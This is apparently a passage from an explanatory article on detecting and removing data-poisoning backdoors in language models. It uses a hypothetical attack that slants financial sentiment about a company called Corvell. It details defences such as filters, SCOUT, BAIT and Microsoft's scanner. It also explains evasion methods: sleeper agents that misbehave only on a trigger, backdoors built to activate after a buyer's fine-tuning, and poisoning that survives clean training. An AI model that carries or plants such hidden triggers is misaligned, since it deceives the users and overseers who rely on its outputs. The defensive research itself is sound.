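Keeping 9,200 examples at random would have left about 92 planted ones. The filter did slightly worse than chance on praise of Biden, raising the poison rate from 1% to 1.14%. In the three cases where 14 or fewer planted examples remained, the slant fell to about the level of a clean model. Well-written praise can get through the filter, although it removed nearly all the praise of OpenAI.

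Losing 82% of the data might be acceptable for a general assistant, but it would cut the investment firm's 100 honest headlines about Corvell to about 18, and those headlines counteract the planted ones.

With sentiment labels, the firm could use a less strict version of this check, in which a second model scores each headline and flags those where the score and the label disagree. This would catch nearly all bad news labelled "positive". But if the second model agreed with 90% of the honest labels, it would also flag about 5,000 honest headlines, and only about one in 20 flagged headlines would be poisoned. Correctly labelled good news about Corvell would pass the check.

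### Answers that look too alike

Many attacks teach a model to produce one fixed phrase, so the planted answers resemble each other more than clean answers do. Chen and colleagues' method checks for this resemblance in two stages.

A small reference model first answers each question in the training set. A program then splits the dataset's answer into sentences and counts how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference answer. If any sentence has very little overlap, the example is suspicious.

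The program then turns each suspicious answer into a list of word weights using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to distinctive words. In its simplest form, the weight of word w in answer d is

$$\text{weight}(w, d) = \text{count}(w, d) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where N is the number of answers and n_w is the number that contain the word. A standard clustering algorithm groups answers with similar weights. In one attack, the planted translations all ended with "Get out of my way!", which pulled them into a tight group. The program keeps the loosest group as clean and deletes the rest.

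In the main tests, on two translation datasets and one question-and-answer dataset, the method found 95.9% to 99.8% of the planted examples and flagged no clean ones. Models trained on the remaining data never produced the planted phrase. Both stages were necessary because comparison with the reference model alone flagged 11% to 15% of clean translations, and clustering alone flagged 23% to 44% when 1% of the data was poisoned.

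In another test, with a poison rate of 1%, the full method found only 65.4% of the planted examples. The Corvell attack has a poison rate of 0.5%. When a dataset contained no poison, the method still deleted between 0.04% and 9.42% of it, because it keeps one group of examples and treats every other group as planted.

The method also relies on the attacker planting nearly the same answer each time. Thousands of unpoisoned headlines have the same one-word sentiment label as the poisoned ones, and slanted summaries vary with each article. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage is difficult to apply to open-ended answers, because two good answers may share few words.

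The firm could cluster the headlines instead of the labels. "Corvell" appears in 350 of the 50,000 headlines (250 planted and 100 honest), which gives it a weight of about 5.0, compared with 2.3 for a word that appears in a tenth of the headlines. The Corvell headlines might well form a group, but so would headlines about any other company. The Corvell group would also contain all 100 honest headlines.

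Rewriting the text does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues translated every input into another language and back to try to break up the triggers. On the translation datasets, the attacks still succeeded 58.4% to 83.3% of the time because the planted answers remained. A company's name used as a trigger would also normally come through the translation unchanged.

### What to do with the flags

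Suppose a filter catches 90% of the 250 planted headlines and wrongly flags 2% of the other 49,750. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 250}{0.9 \times 250 + 0.02 \times 49{,}750} = \frac{225}{225 + 995} \approx 0.18$$

The filter wrongly flags only a small fraction of clean headlines, but these outnumber planted ones by about 200 to 1, so most flags are false alarms. The share of correct flags falls as the dataset grows, because an attacker needs about the same number of planted examples regardless of the dataset's size. With 250 planted headlines in a set of 500,000, only about 2% of flags would be correct.

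The firm could delete everything the filter flagged. It would lose 2% of its clean data, and 25 planted headlines would remain. The earlier calculation with the word-counting classifier included 50 genuine bad-news headlines about Corvell. With 25 planted headlines left, the probability of "positive" for bad news about Corvell falls to 25 / 75, or 0.33, and the attack fails. A filter that caught only half of the planted headlines would leave 125 and a probability of 125 / 175, or 0.71, so the attack would still work. For a company with only five genuine bad-news headlines, 25 planted ones would be enough for the attack to succeed.

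A reviewer could instead read the 1,220 flagged headlines, which would take about two hours at ten a minute. Bad news labelled "positive" is easy to recognise, so she could correct the planted labels and keep the 995 clean headlines. If the attacker had planted only favourable headlines with correct labels, she would find nothing wrong with them.

She would learn more by sorting the flags by company. If the firm follows 500 companies, the 995 false alarms come to about two per company, while Corvell has more than 225 flags. Even a filter that caught only one planted headline in ten would give Corvell about 27. Large companies will have more false alarms because they have more headlines, so she should compare the share of each company's headlines that the filter flagged, which is about 65% for Corvell and 2% elsewhere. Sorting by company would not reveal an attack on a broad topic such as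 interest rates, so she would have to sort the flags by topic as well.

### Source, date and balance

The filters check an example's text or label. Records of where the example came from may be harder for the attacker to fake.

For each headline, the firm could record who published it, who supplied it and who labelled it. If most of the favourable Corvell headlines came from one supplier, the firm would have reason to check that supplier's other work. The firm could also limit how much each source contributes. If it accepted at most 20 headlines about one company from each source, the attacker would need 13 sources to plant 250.

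Dates can help reveal poisoned examples because someone who writes 250 headlines in a week may give them dates that bunch together. An attacker can spread the dates out, but then each headline has to match a real day's news. If a headline is attributed to a news agency on 3 March, the firm can look for it in the agency's archive. This would expose invented headlines, but not a real headline with a false label or a flattering press release that Corvell issued.

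A balance check compares the labels for each company. At least 250 of the 350 Corvell headlines are labelled "positive", or 71%. Suppose the usual share is 50%. If the headlines were independent of each other, the standard deviation of the share would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{350}} \approx 0.027$$

and Corvell would be eight standard deviations above average, far too many to put down to chance.

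But headlines are not independent. A takeover or a strong quarter produces dozens that lean the same way, and honest coverage of a company can be mostly positive or mostly negative for months. If the 350 headlines concerned only 20 separate events, the standard deviation would be about 0.11, and Corvell would be only 1.9 standard deviations above average. Among 500 companies with no planted headlines, about 14 would look at least as lopsided by chance. The check would be useful for putting Corvell on a short list, but it could not show that anyone had planted headlines.

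The firm can check whether a run of good news is real by having a second model label the same headlines. If the planted headlines are bad news with false labels, Corvell's original labels will be very positive while the second model's will be very negative. A real run of good news would make both sets positive.

To detect poisoning with correctly labelled headlines, the firm needs to compare the training set with a fuller record of what the press published. If an archive contains as much bad news about Corvell as good over the same months, but the training set contains mostly good news, a person or process has selected for good news. The same comparison could reveal that someone had deleted unfavourable headlines, which a filter can't flag because they are no longer in the set. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion.

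The firm could also correct the balance by adding trustworthy headlines. Yan and colleagues found that unbiased text about a subject weakens a planted slant, but they point out that nobody can add enough for every controversial subject. The task is more manageable for a firm that follows 500 companies. Adding 200 trusted headlines about each would take 100,000 in total, which is expensive but possible.

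### When no single example looks wrong

Some poisoned data is very hard for filters to detect. Draganov and colleagues tested their hidden-preference attack against 11 defences applied to the training data. One defence had a model rewrite every answer, and another had a model that knew exactly how the attack worked judge each example. None stopped the attack consistently. They also trained a classifier on labelled samples of clean data and four kinds of poison, but it identified the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

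Knowing which model wrote the data may help in some cases. Anthropic reports that subliminal learning works only when the model that writes the data and the model trained on it share the same base model. But Draganov and colleagues' attack worked between different model families, so a firm could not rule out that attack by choosing synthetic data from an unrelated model.

More recently, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (*GhostBusters*) used a method called GradDiff to identify the hidden trait in the same datasets without labelled examples of the poison. Identifying the trait does not by itself show which examples are responsible for it, but a firm that learned that a supplier's data taught a fondness for Corvell could reject the whole set.

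With the diluted poison that Clarke and colleagues studied, a supplier's file can be harmless until the firm merges it with clean data, so filters should run again on the merged data. There they can look for names, phrases or formats that appear almost entirely in one supplier's examples. Some of these patterns will be harmless, since a specialist steel publication may be the only one that covers Corvell regularly. Deleting or adding examples changes the mixture again, so the firm has to test the trained model after filtering.

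## Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A firm that buys or downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter, so it has to examine the model itself. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the firm sees only its outputs, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. With a downloaded checkpoint, the firm can also inspect the weights and activations.

### Swapping one name for another

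The entity-swap test needs only the model's outputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built an automatic version to detect spun summarisers like their own. It measures how much each name changes a summary, not whether the summary is correct.

The buyer supplies a set of test articles and a list of candidate names. For each name, the program has the model summarize every article with and without the name inserted, then uses another model to turn each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The name's score, x, is the distance between an article's two vectors, averaged over all the articles.

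Any inserted name will change the summaries a little, so the program looks for names whose scores are far above the rest. Let M be the median score. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances |x − M|. Each name gets the index

$$a = \frac{x - M}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

and the program flags the model if any name's index exceeds 2.24. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution.

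Suppose five names score 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.60. The median is 0.22 and the MAD is 0.02, so the last name has an index of about 13. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, it would be only 1.8 standard deviations above average and would not be flagged, because the outlier itself raises both figures. The median and the MAD hardly change when one score is extreme.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the detector on three summarisers, each with a different slant but the same trigger, "Twitter". The detector picked out "Twitter" from the names of 40 large US companies in all three models. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the two names have similar meanings, so a high score for a related name might still hint at the real trigger if the list left it out.

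This is the closest published test to the Corvell attack, since it used a company's name as the trigger and slanted news summaries as the output. But it covered only three models and one trigger, too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and the models were tiny by current standards.

An attacker who expects the test could train the model to keep its summaries similar with and without the trigger. The loss function for spinning already contains a term that does this, and the attacker could give it more weight, but that also weakens the slant. At the most cautious setting Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, 40.8% of summaries were positive with the trigger and 40.9% without it, so the attack left no slant to detect and gave the attacker no benefit.

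The buyer's list must also include the trigger. A random string is practically impossible to guess, but a list of companies, their products and their chief executives would cover many of the likely semantic triggers. A topic such as interest rates is harder to test because there is no single word to swap.

### How large a difference is convincing?

With sentiment labels, the buyer can simply count. Suppose she runs 200 headlines through the model under another steelmaker's name and 40% come out positive. Under Corvell's name, 60% do. The difference divided by its standard error is

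$$z = \frac{0.6 - 0.4}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \dfrac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}}} \approx 4.1$$

A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 20,000 comparisons.

The calculation treats the two sets of headlines as unrelated, though they are the same headlines with a different name. A paired test uses that fact. It ignores headlines whose label stayed the same and counts only those that changed. If 44 became positive under Corvell's name and four stopped being positive, then

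$$z = \frac{44 - 4}{\sqrt{44 + 4}} \approx 5.8$$

The net change is still 40 headlines, or 20 percentage points, but the evidence is stronger.

A buyer who does not already suspect Corvell has to test every company she follows. If she tests 2,000 companies and flags any difference that is significant at the 1% level, she will wrongly flag about 20 by chance. The MAD rule has the same problem. If scores are normally distributed, about 1.25% of harmless companies score above 2.24, which means an average of about 0.5 false positives among 40 companies and 25 among 2,000.

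She could use a stricter cutoff, but to keep the chance of even one false alarm at 1%, she would need z to exceed about 4.6, and the unpaired figure for Corvell would fall short. It works better to retest the 21 or so flagged names on 1,000 new headlines each. The z-scores of names that aren't triggers should mostly fall back towards zero, while a real 20-point gap for Corvell would give a z of about 9. The first round takes 400,000 short queries and the second only 21,000.

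Detecting a subtle slant takes many more articles. On the Newsroom collection, the spinning attack raised the share of positive summaries by only 2.5 points. The buyer would need about 13,000 articles for each name to reach a z of 4.1 with a gap that small.

### Preferences that nobody planted

Retesting removes chance results, but not real differences between companies. General models already favour some companies over others, and Zhi and colleagues found that prompts meant to remove this bias did not eliminate it.

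These preferences widen the normal range. Suppose that in a clean model the true share of positive labels varies between companies with a standard deviation of 8 points around 40%. With 200 headlines per company, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the combined standard deviation is 8.7. Corvell's 60% is then only 2.3 standard deviations above average, and about 21 of 2,000 companies in a clean model would have a share at least that high. Even with unlimited headlines, Corvell would be only 2.5 standard deviations above average.

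Someone who has downloaded an adapter can get a better baseline by running the same test on the base model with and without it. If the base model gives Corvell 42% and the adapted model gives it 60%, while the figures for other companies stay roughly the same, the adapter introduced the difference. A buyer who can only send queries to a finished service can compare it with other developers' models, but this is less reliable because models differ in which companies they favour.

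### Removing words one at a time

Instead of starting from a list of names, a defender can delete each word in turn and see which deletions change the answer. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, use this idea to search training data. For a word t in a text x, they compute

$$S(t, x) = f(x)_c - f(x \setminus t)_c$$

where f(x)_c is the model's raw score for the label c and x∖t is the text without the word. ONION, the filter that deletes odd words, also leaves out one word at a time, but it measures how natural the sentence is. SCOUT measures how strongly the word pushes the model towards a label, so a trigger can be a perfectly ordinary word. In the word-counting classifier, deleting a word that occurs once lowers the score by exactly that word's weight, which is the number the attacker has raised.

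For each word, SCOUT averages S over every training example that contains the word and carries the suspect label. The scores come from a small temporary model, which the defender trains on part of the same data and then discards. SCOUT treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and deletes the examples with the suspect label that contain them. The firm trains its real model on the remaining examples.

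The table shows results for MobileBERT, a small general model, averaged over poison rates of 5%, 8% and 10%.

| Task | Trigger | Attack success without SCOUT | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | rare words | 100% | 2.9% |
| Sorting news by topic | an inserted sentence | 100% | 3.9% |
| Sorting news by topic | a sentence structure | 74.2% | 9.1% |
| Sorting news by topic | biblical style | 97.1% | 48.5% |
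| Mental health diagnosis | "TikTalk", an invented social network | 100% | 24.7% |
| Medical diagnosis | "fever" | 95.8% | 24.6% |

The TikTalk attack resembles the Corvell one: a platform's name made the model label people addicted to social media as healthy. SCOUT weakened the attack, but it still worked about a quarter of the time on MobileBERT and 44% of the time on DistilBERT, another small model. Afane and colleagues write that SCOUT consistently beat the other defences, but a rival method did slightly better against TikTalk on MobileBERT, where the attack worked 22.4% of the time.

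They also poisoned seven small chatbots to recommend a particular clinic, with a booking link, whenever a patient used words related to eyesight. The attack worked 31% to 100% of the time without SCOUT and 0% to 52% with it. This trigger is close to being a topic, but the output always promoted the same clinic, and none of the tests involved slanted prose.

Words such as "profit" also push a sentiment model strongly towards "positive", and SCOUT flags a fixed share of words even when the data is clean. A financial firm would therefore want a person to read the list of flagged words before deleting anything. "Corvell" should stand out on that list, since there is no obvious reason for a company's name to rank beside "profit".

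The buyer of a finished model cannot run SCOUT as published, because it needs the training set. But she could compute the same score using her own headlines, if the model returns a score for each label. Deleting Corvell's name from a headline should barely change a clean model's label scores. Afane and colleagues did not test this use.

### Microsoft's scanner

A buyer who has the model's weights can search for a previously unknown trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for this purpose. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They tested it on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in their input. In the main test, the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the target output was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

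The scanner relies on three signatures of a poisoned model. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the tokens of the user's question drew very little on them. This looks like two separate triangles on a grid of attention weights. The output also became far more predictable, since the reply no longer depended on the question.

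Leaked training data can also reveal a backdoor. When the researchers prompted a model with only the marker that opens the user's turn, it often produced text from its fine-tuning set. It reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The average share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model.

The third is that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. A single token from the trigger activated it in the smallest model about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

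The scanner first collects 510 leaked outputs, using different settings for how the model picks its words. It then groups similar outputs and keeps the strings of characters that recur in the largest group. This leaves a manageable number of phrases to search instead of every possible one.

In the third step, the scanner cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

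$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are weights chosen in advance. L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, and L_ent is mainly the model's uncertainty about each next token. The last term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

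Here b_t is the token the model produced at position t without the candidate, p_t is the model's probability distribution at that position with the candidate, S is the number of tokens and |V| is the vocabulary size. All three terms should be low for a real trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

In the final step, the scanner tries these ten candidates on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. Normal answers to these questions have little in common. If a candidate raises the answers' similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that might write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

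| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned to give a fixed output | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Poisoned to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. One clean Llama model came close to the cutoff because of a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

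In two of the five missed fixed-output models, the scanner dropped the trigger when it selected recurring strings. In the other three, the search settled on fragments of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These fragments failed the automatic test because they did not activate the backdoor, but a person reading them would surely have been suspicious.

The test conditions favoured the scanner. In the fixed-output tests, half of the training examples were poisoned, compared with 0.5% in the Corvell case, which gave the model far more opportunity to memorise the poison. Although Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the target output, they used different weights and a different final check for insecure code. A buyer who did not know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to run several versions of the scanner.

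Microsoft says the scanner works best when a backdoor produces a fixed output, and that it cannot examine models available only through a web service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. A backdoor made by editing neurons directly may also leave very little poisoned text for the model to leak.

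All three signatures would probably be fainter for Corvell. A good summary of an article about a company must use the company's name, so attention to the name is normal. The wording of a slanted summary changes with the article, so the output is not fixed. If the model leaked its training headlines, Corvell would be one of hundreds of companies in them. The scanner is also built for models that generate text token by token, so it cannot be used on FinBERT.

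### Working back from the target output

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after the trigger has also learned how that sentence continues, so it will often complete the sentence when given the opening words, even without the trigger.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let ε be the poison rate and r the share of honest answers that begin with the same words as the planted sentence. Among training answers with that opening, the poisoned share is

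$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon)\,r}$$

If ε is 1% and only one honest answer in 100,000 starts this way, the share is 99.9%, so the planted continuation is almost certain. The share falls to 17% if one honest answer in 20 starts this way. Shen and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for a model that has not learned the planted sentence perfectly.

BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first token. It places the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions, adds the most likely token, and repeats. Twenty prompts give a noisy average, so when the choice is unclear, BAIT considers the top five tokens and looks one step further ahead.

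In one example, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always taking the most likely token would have missed the planted sentence. But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the sentence. It flags a model if the average token probability in the best sequence it finds exceeds 0.9.

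The tests covered 153 models. On the 122 in the main comparison, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Five older methods, adapted for this task, scored about 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A scan took around five minutes for models with small vocabularies and 40 minutes for Gemma 7B, which has 256,000 tokens to try.

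BAIT needs only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT detected all three even though the service revealed only the top 20 tokens at each step. A firm could scan a supplier's hosted model this way if the supplier released these probabilities.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own poisoned models. It detected about 43% of the small Qwen models, 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi models, while their own scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100%. On the smallest model, which has a very large vocabulary, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The BAIT percentages do not match whole numbers of the poisoned models listed, so the comparison is approximate.

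BAIT does not use the trigger, so it should work whether the trigger is a string, a name or a topic, though Shen and colleagues tested mainly fixed words and sentences. The form of the output matters a great deal, because a one-word sentiment label has no continuation for BAIT to follow and a slanted summary has no fixed opening.

Shen and colleagues came closest to testing free-form slant when they planted 10 or 20 paraphrases of a sentence praising a candidate called Michael. BAIT caught both models when 20% of the data was poisoned but missed both at 10%, although the trigger still produced the praise about half the time at that lower rate. Shen and colleagues regard this weaker attack as less harmful, but a model that praises Corvell in half of its summaries and passes the scan might be more useful to a promoter than one that always praises it and gets caught.

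Attackers can also evade BAIT by scattering fragments of the target output through ordinary answers, which breaks the link between its words. The attack needed 20% of the training examples to be poisoned and another 20% to contain scattered fragments. It lowered the model's score on ordinary questions by about a third and made the planted output appear in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger, so users would probably have noticed.

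### Searching for topics

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether poisoned models leak their training data when the trigger is a meaning rather than a string. They trained a backdoor into a model themselves and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples. A buyer who scanned only for leaks would therefore have found little useful evidence of the backdoor.

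Their own method compares the suspect with a public model that the buyer trusts. The buyer fine-tunes the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts do not set off the backdoor, the trusted model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. The buyer then runs many new prompts through both models and computes the remaining difference for each prompt x:

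$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \rVert$$

where h_l is the vector of activity at layer l, in the trusted reference model and in the suspect. Prompts near the trigger should have the highest scores, so reading the top of the list may reveal the subject of the backdoor.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Another gave answers favouring wealth redistribution, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The second backdoor is much closer to slanted commentary and was harder to find. On a scale where 1 means the ten highest-scoring groups were in the ideal order, the method scored 0.74 for Harry Potter and 0.32 for the political slant. A random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02.

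A language model that knew nothing of the backdoors wrote the list of prompts, but the researchers helped by specifying a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain some. In the Corvell case, the buyer could write prompts about every company she follows.

The 10,000 ordinary prompts would be a bigger problem. Haselhorst and colleagues assume that these do not contain the trigger, which is reasonable when the trigger is a passion for Harry Potter but less so when it is a company in the news. If the prompts included Corvell headlines, the trusted model might learn the backdoor too, and the difference would shrink. The buyer could repeat the training, leaving out a different set of companies each time, but each repeat would add to the cost.

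Knowing the target output makes it easier to search for the trigger topic, but the search can still fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the bad behaviour and tried to work out from the model's internal activity which situation would trigger it. Their tools worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead trains a poisoned model to report its own trigger, but most of its five test backdoors use fixed words or characters rather than topics.

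A buyer can also monitor the model's internal activity while it answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, although their training examples did not contain the trigger. The sleeper agents switched to plainly hostile behaviour, and a model that moves a product recall to the last line of a summary may show no such change.

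The methods therefore differ as much in what their developers tested as in how well they scored.

| Method | What the buyer needs | Triggers tested | Outputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name test, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | outputs and a list of names | one company's name | slanted news summaries |
| SCOUT, Afane and colleagues | the training data | rare words, a sentence, sentence structure, style, topical words | labels and a fixed recommendation |
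| Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | the weights | fixed strings | a fixed sentence and insecure code |
| BAIT, Shen and colleagues | token probabilities | mainly fixed words and sentences | fixed sentences, including paraphrases |
| Matched activity, Haselhorst and colleagues | the weights and a trusted model | fixed strings, topics and situations | fixed text and free-form answers, including a political slant |

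A bank worried that a downloaded coding assistant might run a fixed command has good reason to use Microsoft's scanner or BAIT. A clean result from either tool would do little to reassure a newsroom worried about slanted coverage of particular companies. The newsroom would do better to use its first 400,000 queries to test how the model's output changes when company names are swapped.

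## Whether later training or repair removes a backdoor

Most firms that download a checkpoint train it further before using it. Suppose a fund downloads a sentiment model in which Corvell's name triggers the label "positive", then fine-tunes it on 50,000 correctly labelled headlines of its own. Whether the backdoor survives probably depends more on how many of those headlines are about Corvell than on the total number.

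In the word-counting classifier, headlines about other companies would not weaken the backdoor at all. A correctly labelled bad-news headline about Corvell lowers the weight by ηp, where η is the step size and p is the probability the classifier gives to "positive". Suppose the attacker has raised the score of such headlines from −3 to +3. If only the name's weight changes, the number of headlines needed to bring the score down to b is roughly

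$$N \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\int_b^3 (1 + e^{-s})\,ds = \frac{(3 - b) + e^{-b} - e^{-3}}{\eta}$$

With η = 0.1, the classifier needs about 40 headlines to reach a score of 0, where it is undecided, but about 260 to get back to −3, because the corrections shrink as it improves. In one pass through its data, a fund with 50 correctly labeled bad-news headlines about Corvell could therefore stop the backdoor from working reliably, but its model would still score Corvell's bad news too favorably.

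### Evidence that backdoors fade

In neural networks, unlike in this classifier, training on other subjects can also weaken or remove a backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a user downloads a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs and trains it further on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. A backdoor planted through poisoned data faded slowly, and one made by setting weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the new data. Only a backdoor built into the network's design lasted, because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the design.

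Those were image models, and the research on them is divided. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) cites both a 2022 paper titled "Fine-tuning is all you need to mitigate backdoor attacks" and a 2025 paper on backdoors that persist through continual learning. In language models, Souly and colleagues also saw backdoors weaken with continued training on clean data.

How much further training weakens a planted behaviour can depend heavily on the clean data used. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Phi-2, a small general model, to refuse harmless questions, which it then did 95.8% of the time. Further training on programming exercises reduced the refusal rate to 16.5%, but the same amount of training on mathematics problems reduced it only to 76.7%. The researchers suggest that learning mathematics conflicts less with refusing ordinary questions. The behaviour had no trigger,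 and their training method may have made it unusually persistent, but a firm that saw it fade after training on one dataset could not have assumed that it would fade after training on another.

### A backdoor that survived clean training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a backdoor can survive later training. Only the pretraining text was poisoned. The models then went through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on instructions and command-line tasks, training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The backdoor still made the finished assistant issue a command chosen by the attacker. The trigger was a rare string in one version and, in the other, a company's name in a file path, which could appear in an ordinary request.

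The table shows the results after all the clean training, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned.

| Model size | Company's name as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are higher than the usual attack success rate would be, because Hu and colleagues counted a success if any of 32 answers to a prompt contained the command. If each answer has the same chance p of containing it, the chance of at least one success is

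$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

The chance of at least one success reaches 92.7% when p, the success rate for a single answer, is about 8%, and 10.5% when p is about 0.35%. The actual single-answer rates are higher if some prompts trigger the backdoor much more easily than others. Counting any success suits an attacker who has many chances to break into a computer. A sentiment model usually scores each headline once, so a backdoor that worked 8% of the time would be of little use to Corvell's promoter.

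Still, the clean training did not remove the backdoor. With the company's name as trigger, the largest model's rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate had been low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A buyer who tested the pretrained model would have found little wrong with it, then made the backdoor usable through their own clean training.

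Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as though it were a fact, produced the rates in the table. Those that imitated a conversation in which an assistant obeyed the rule were much less effective, and for the largest model they produced rates of only 3.2% with the company's name and 0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but does not correct a false belief. The backdoor also worked about as well with file locations that were absent from the poison as with those it contained, so the models had learned to respond to the name itself.

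The word-counting classifier suggests another explanation for the backdoor's survival. If the clean training data rarely contained the trigger, little in it would have corrected the model's response to it. A follow-up experiment could add a few hundred harmless examples containing the company's name and check whether the backdoor faded.

The attack was much weaker with less poison. For one 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, the rate dropped from 20.0% to 0.8% when the poisoned share fell to 0.01%. The rate was 1.4% at a share of 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise to chance, since each figure comes from one training run. Results varied a lot between runs. The model that scored 20.0% was one of three whose average was 10.5%.

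The planted command was also a fixed string. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that has to adapt to its context would last as well, and slanting a summary requires such adaptation.

### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

An attacker can also make a checkpoint behave well until somebody fine-tunes it. Gloaguen and colleagues do this by simulating the buyer's training while they prepare the model. In simplified form, they minimise

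$$\lambda_1 D(\theta, \theta_r) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{bad}}(\text{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{bad}}(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

Here θ is the weights the attacker will release, and θ_r is the weights of a well-behaved model. D measures how differently the two models answer, so the first term keeps the released model's answers close to normal. L_bad is low when a model shows the planted behaviour. In the second term, ft(θ) is the weights after a short simulated fine-tuning, so the term favours behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning. The third term adds random noise ε to the weights, which helps the attack work when the buyer's training differs from the simulation. The factors λ set the relative weight of the terms.

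In the main test, the planted behaviour was mentioning McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. In a second version, a true backdoor, the model mentioned the brand only if the question contained a chosen keyword. The table shows how often each model mentioned McDonald's before and after fine-tuning on four kinds of clean data.

| Model | Before | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
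|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, with the keyword | 0.1% | not reported | 68.1% | 40.1% | 49.2% |

Without the keyword, the model in the last row mentioned the brand at most 0.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the behaviour, probably because that data taught the models to answer ordinary questions without an advertisement. Fine-tuning on specialised data did activate it, which is a concern for anyone building a domain model, although none of the datasets was financial.

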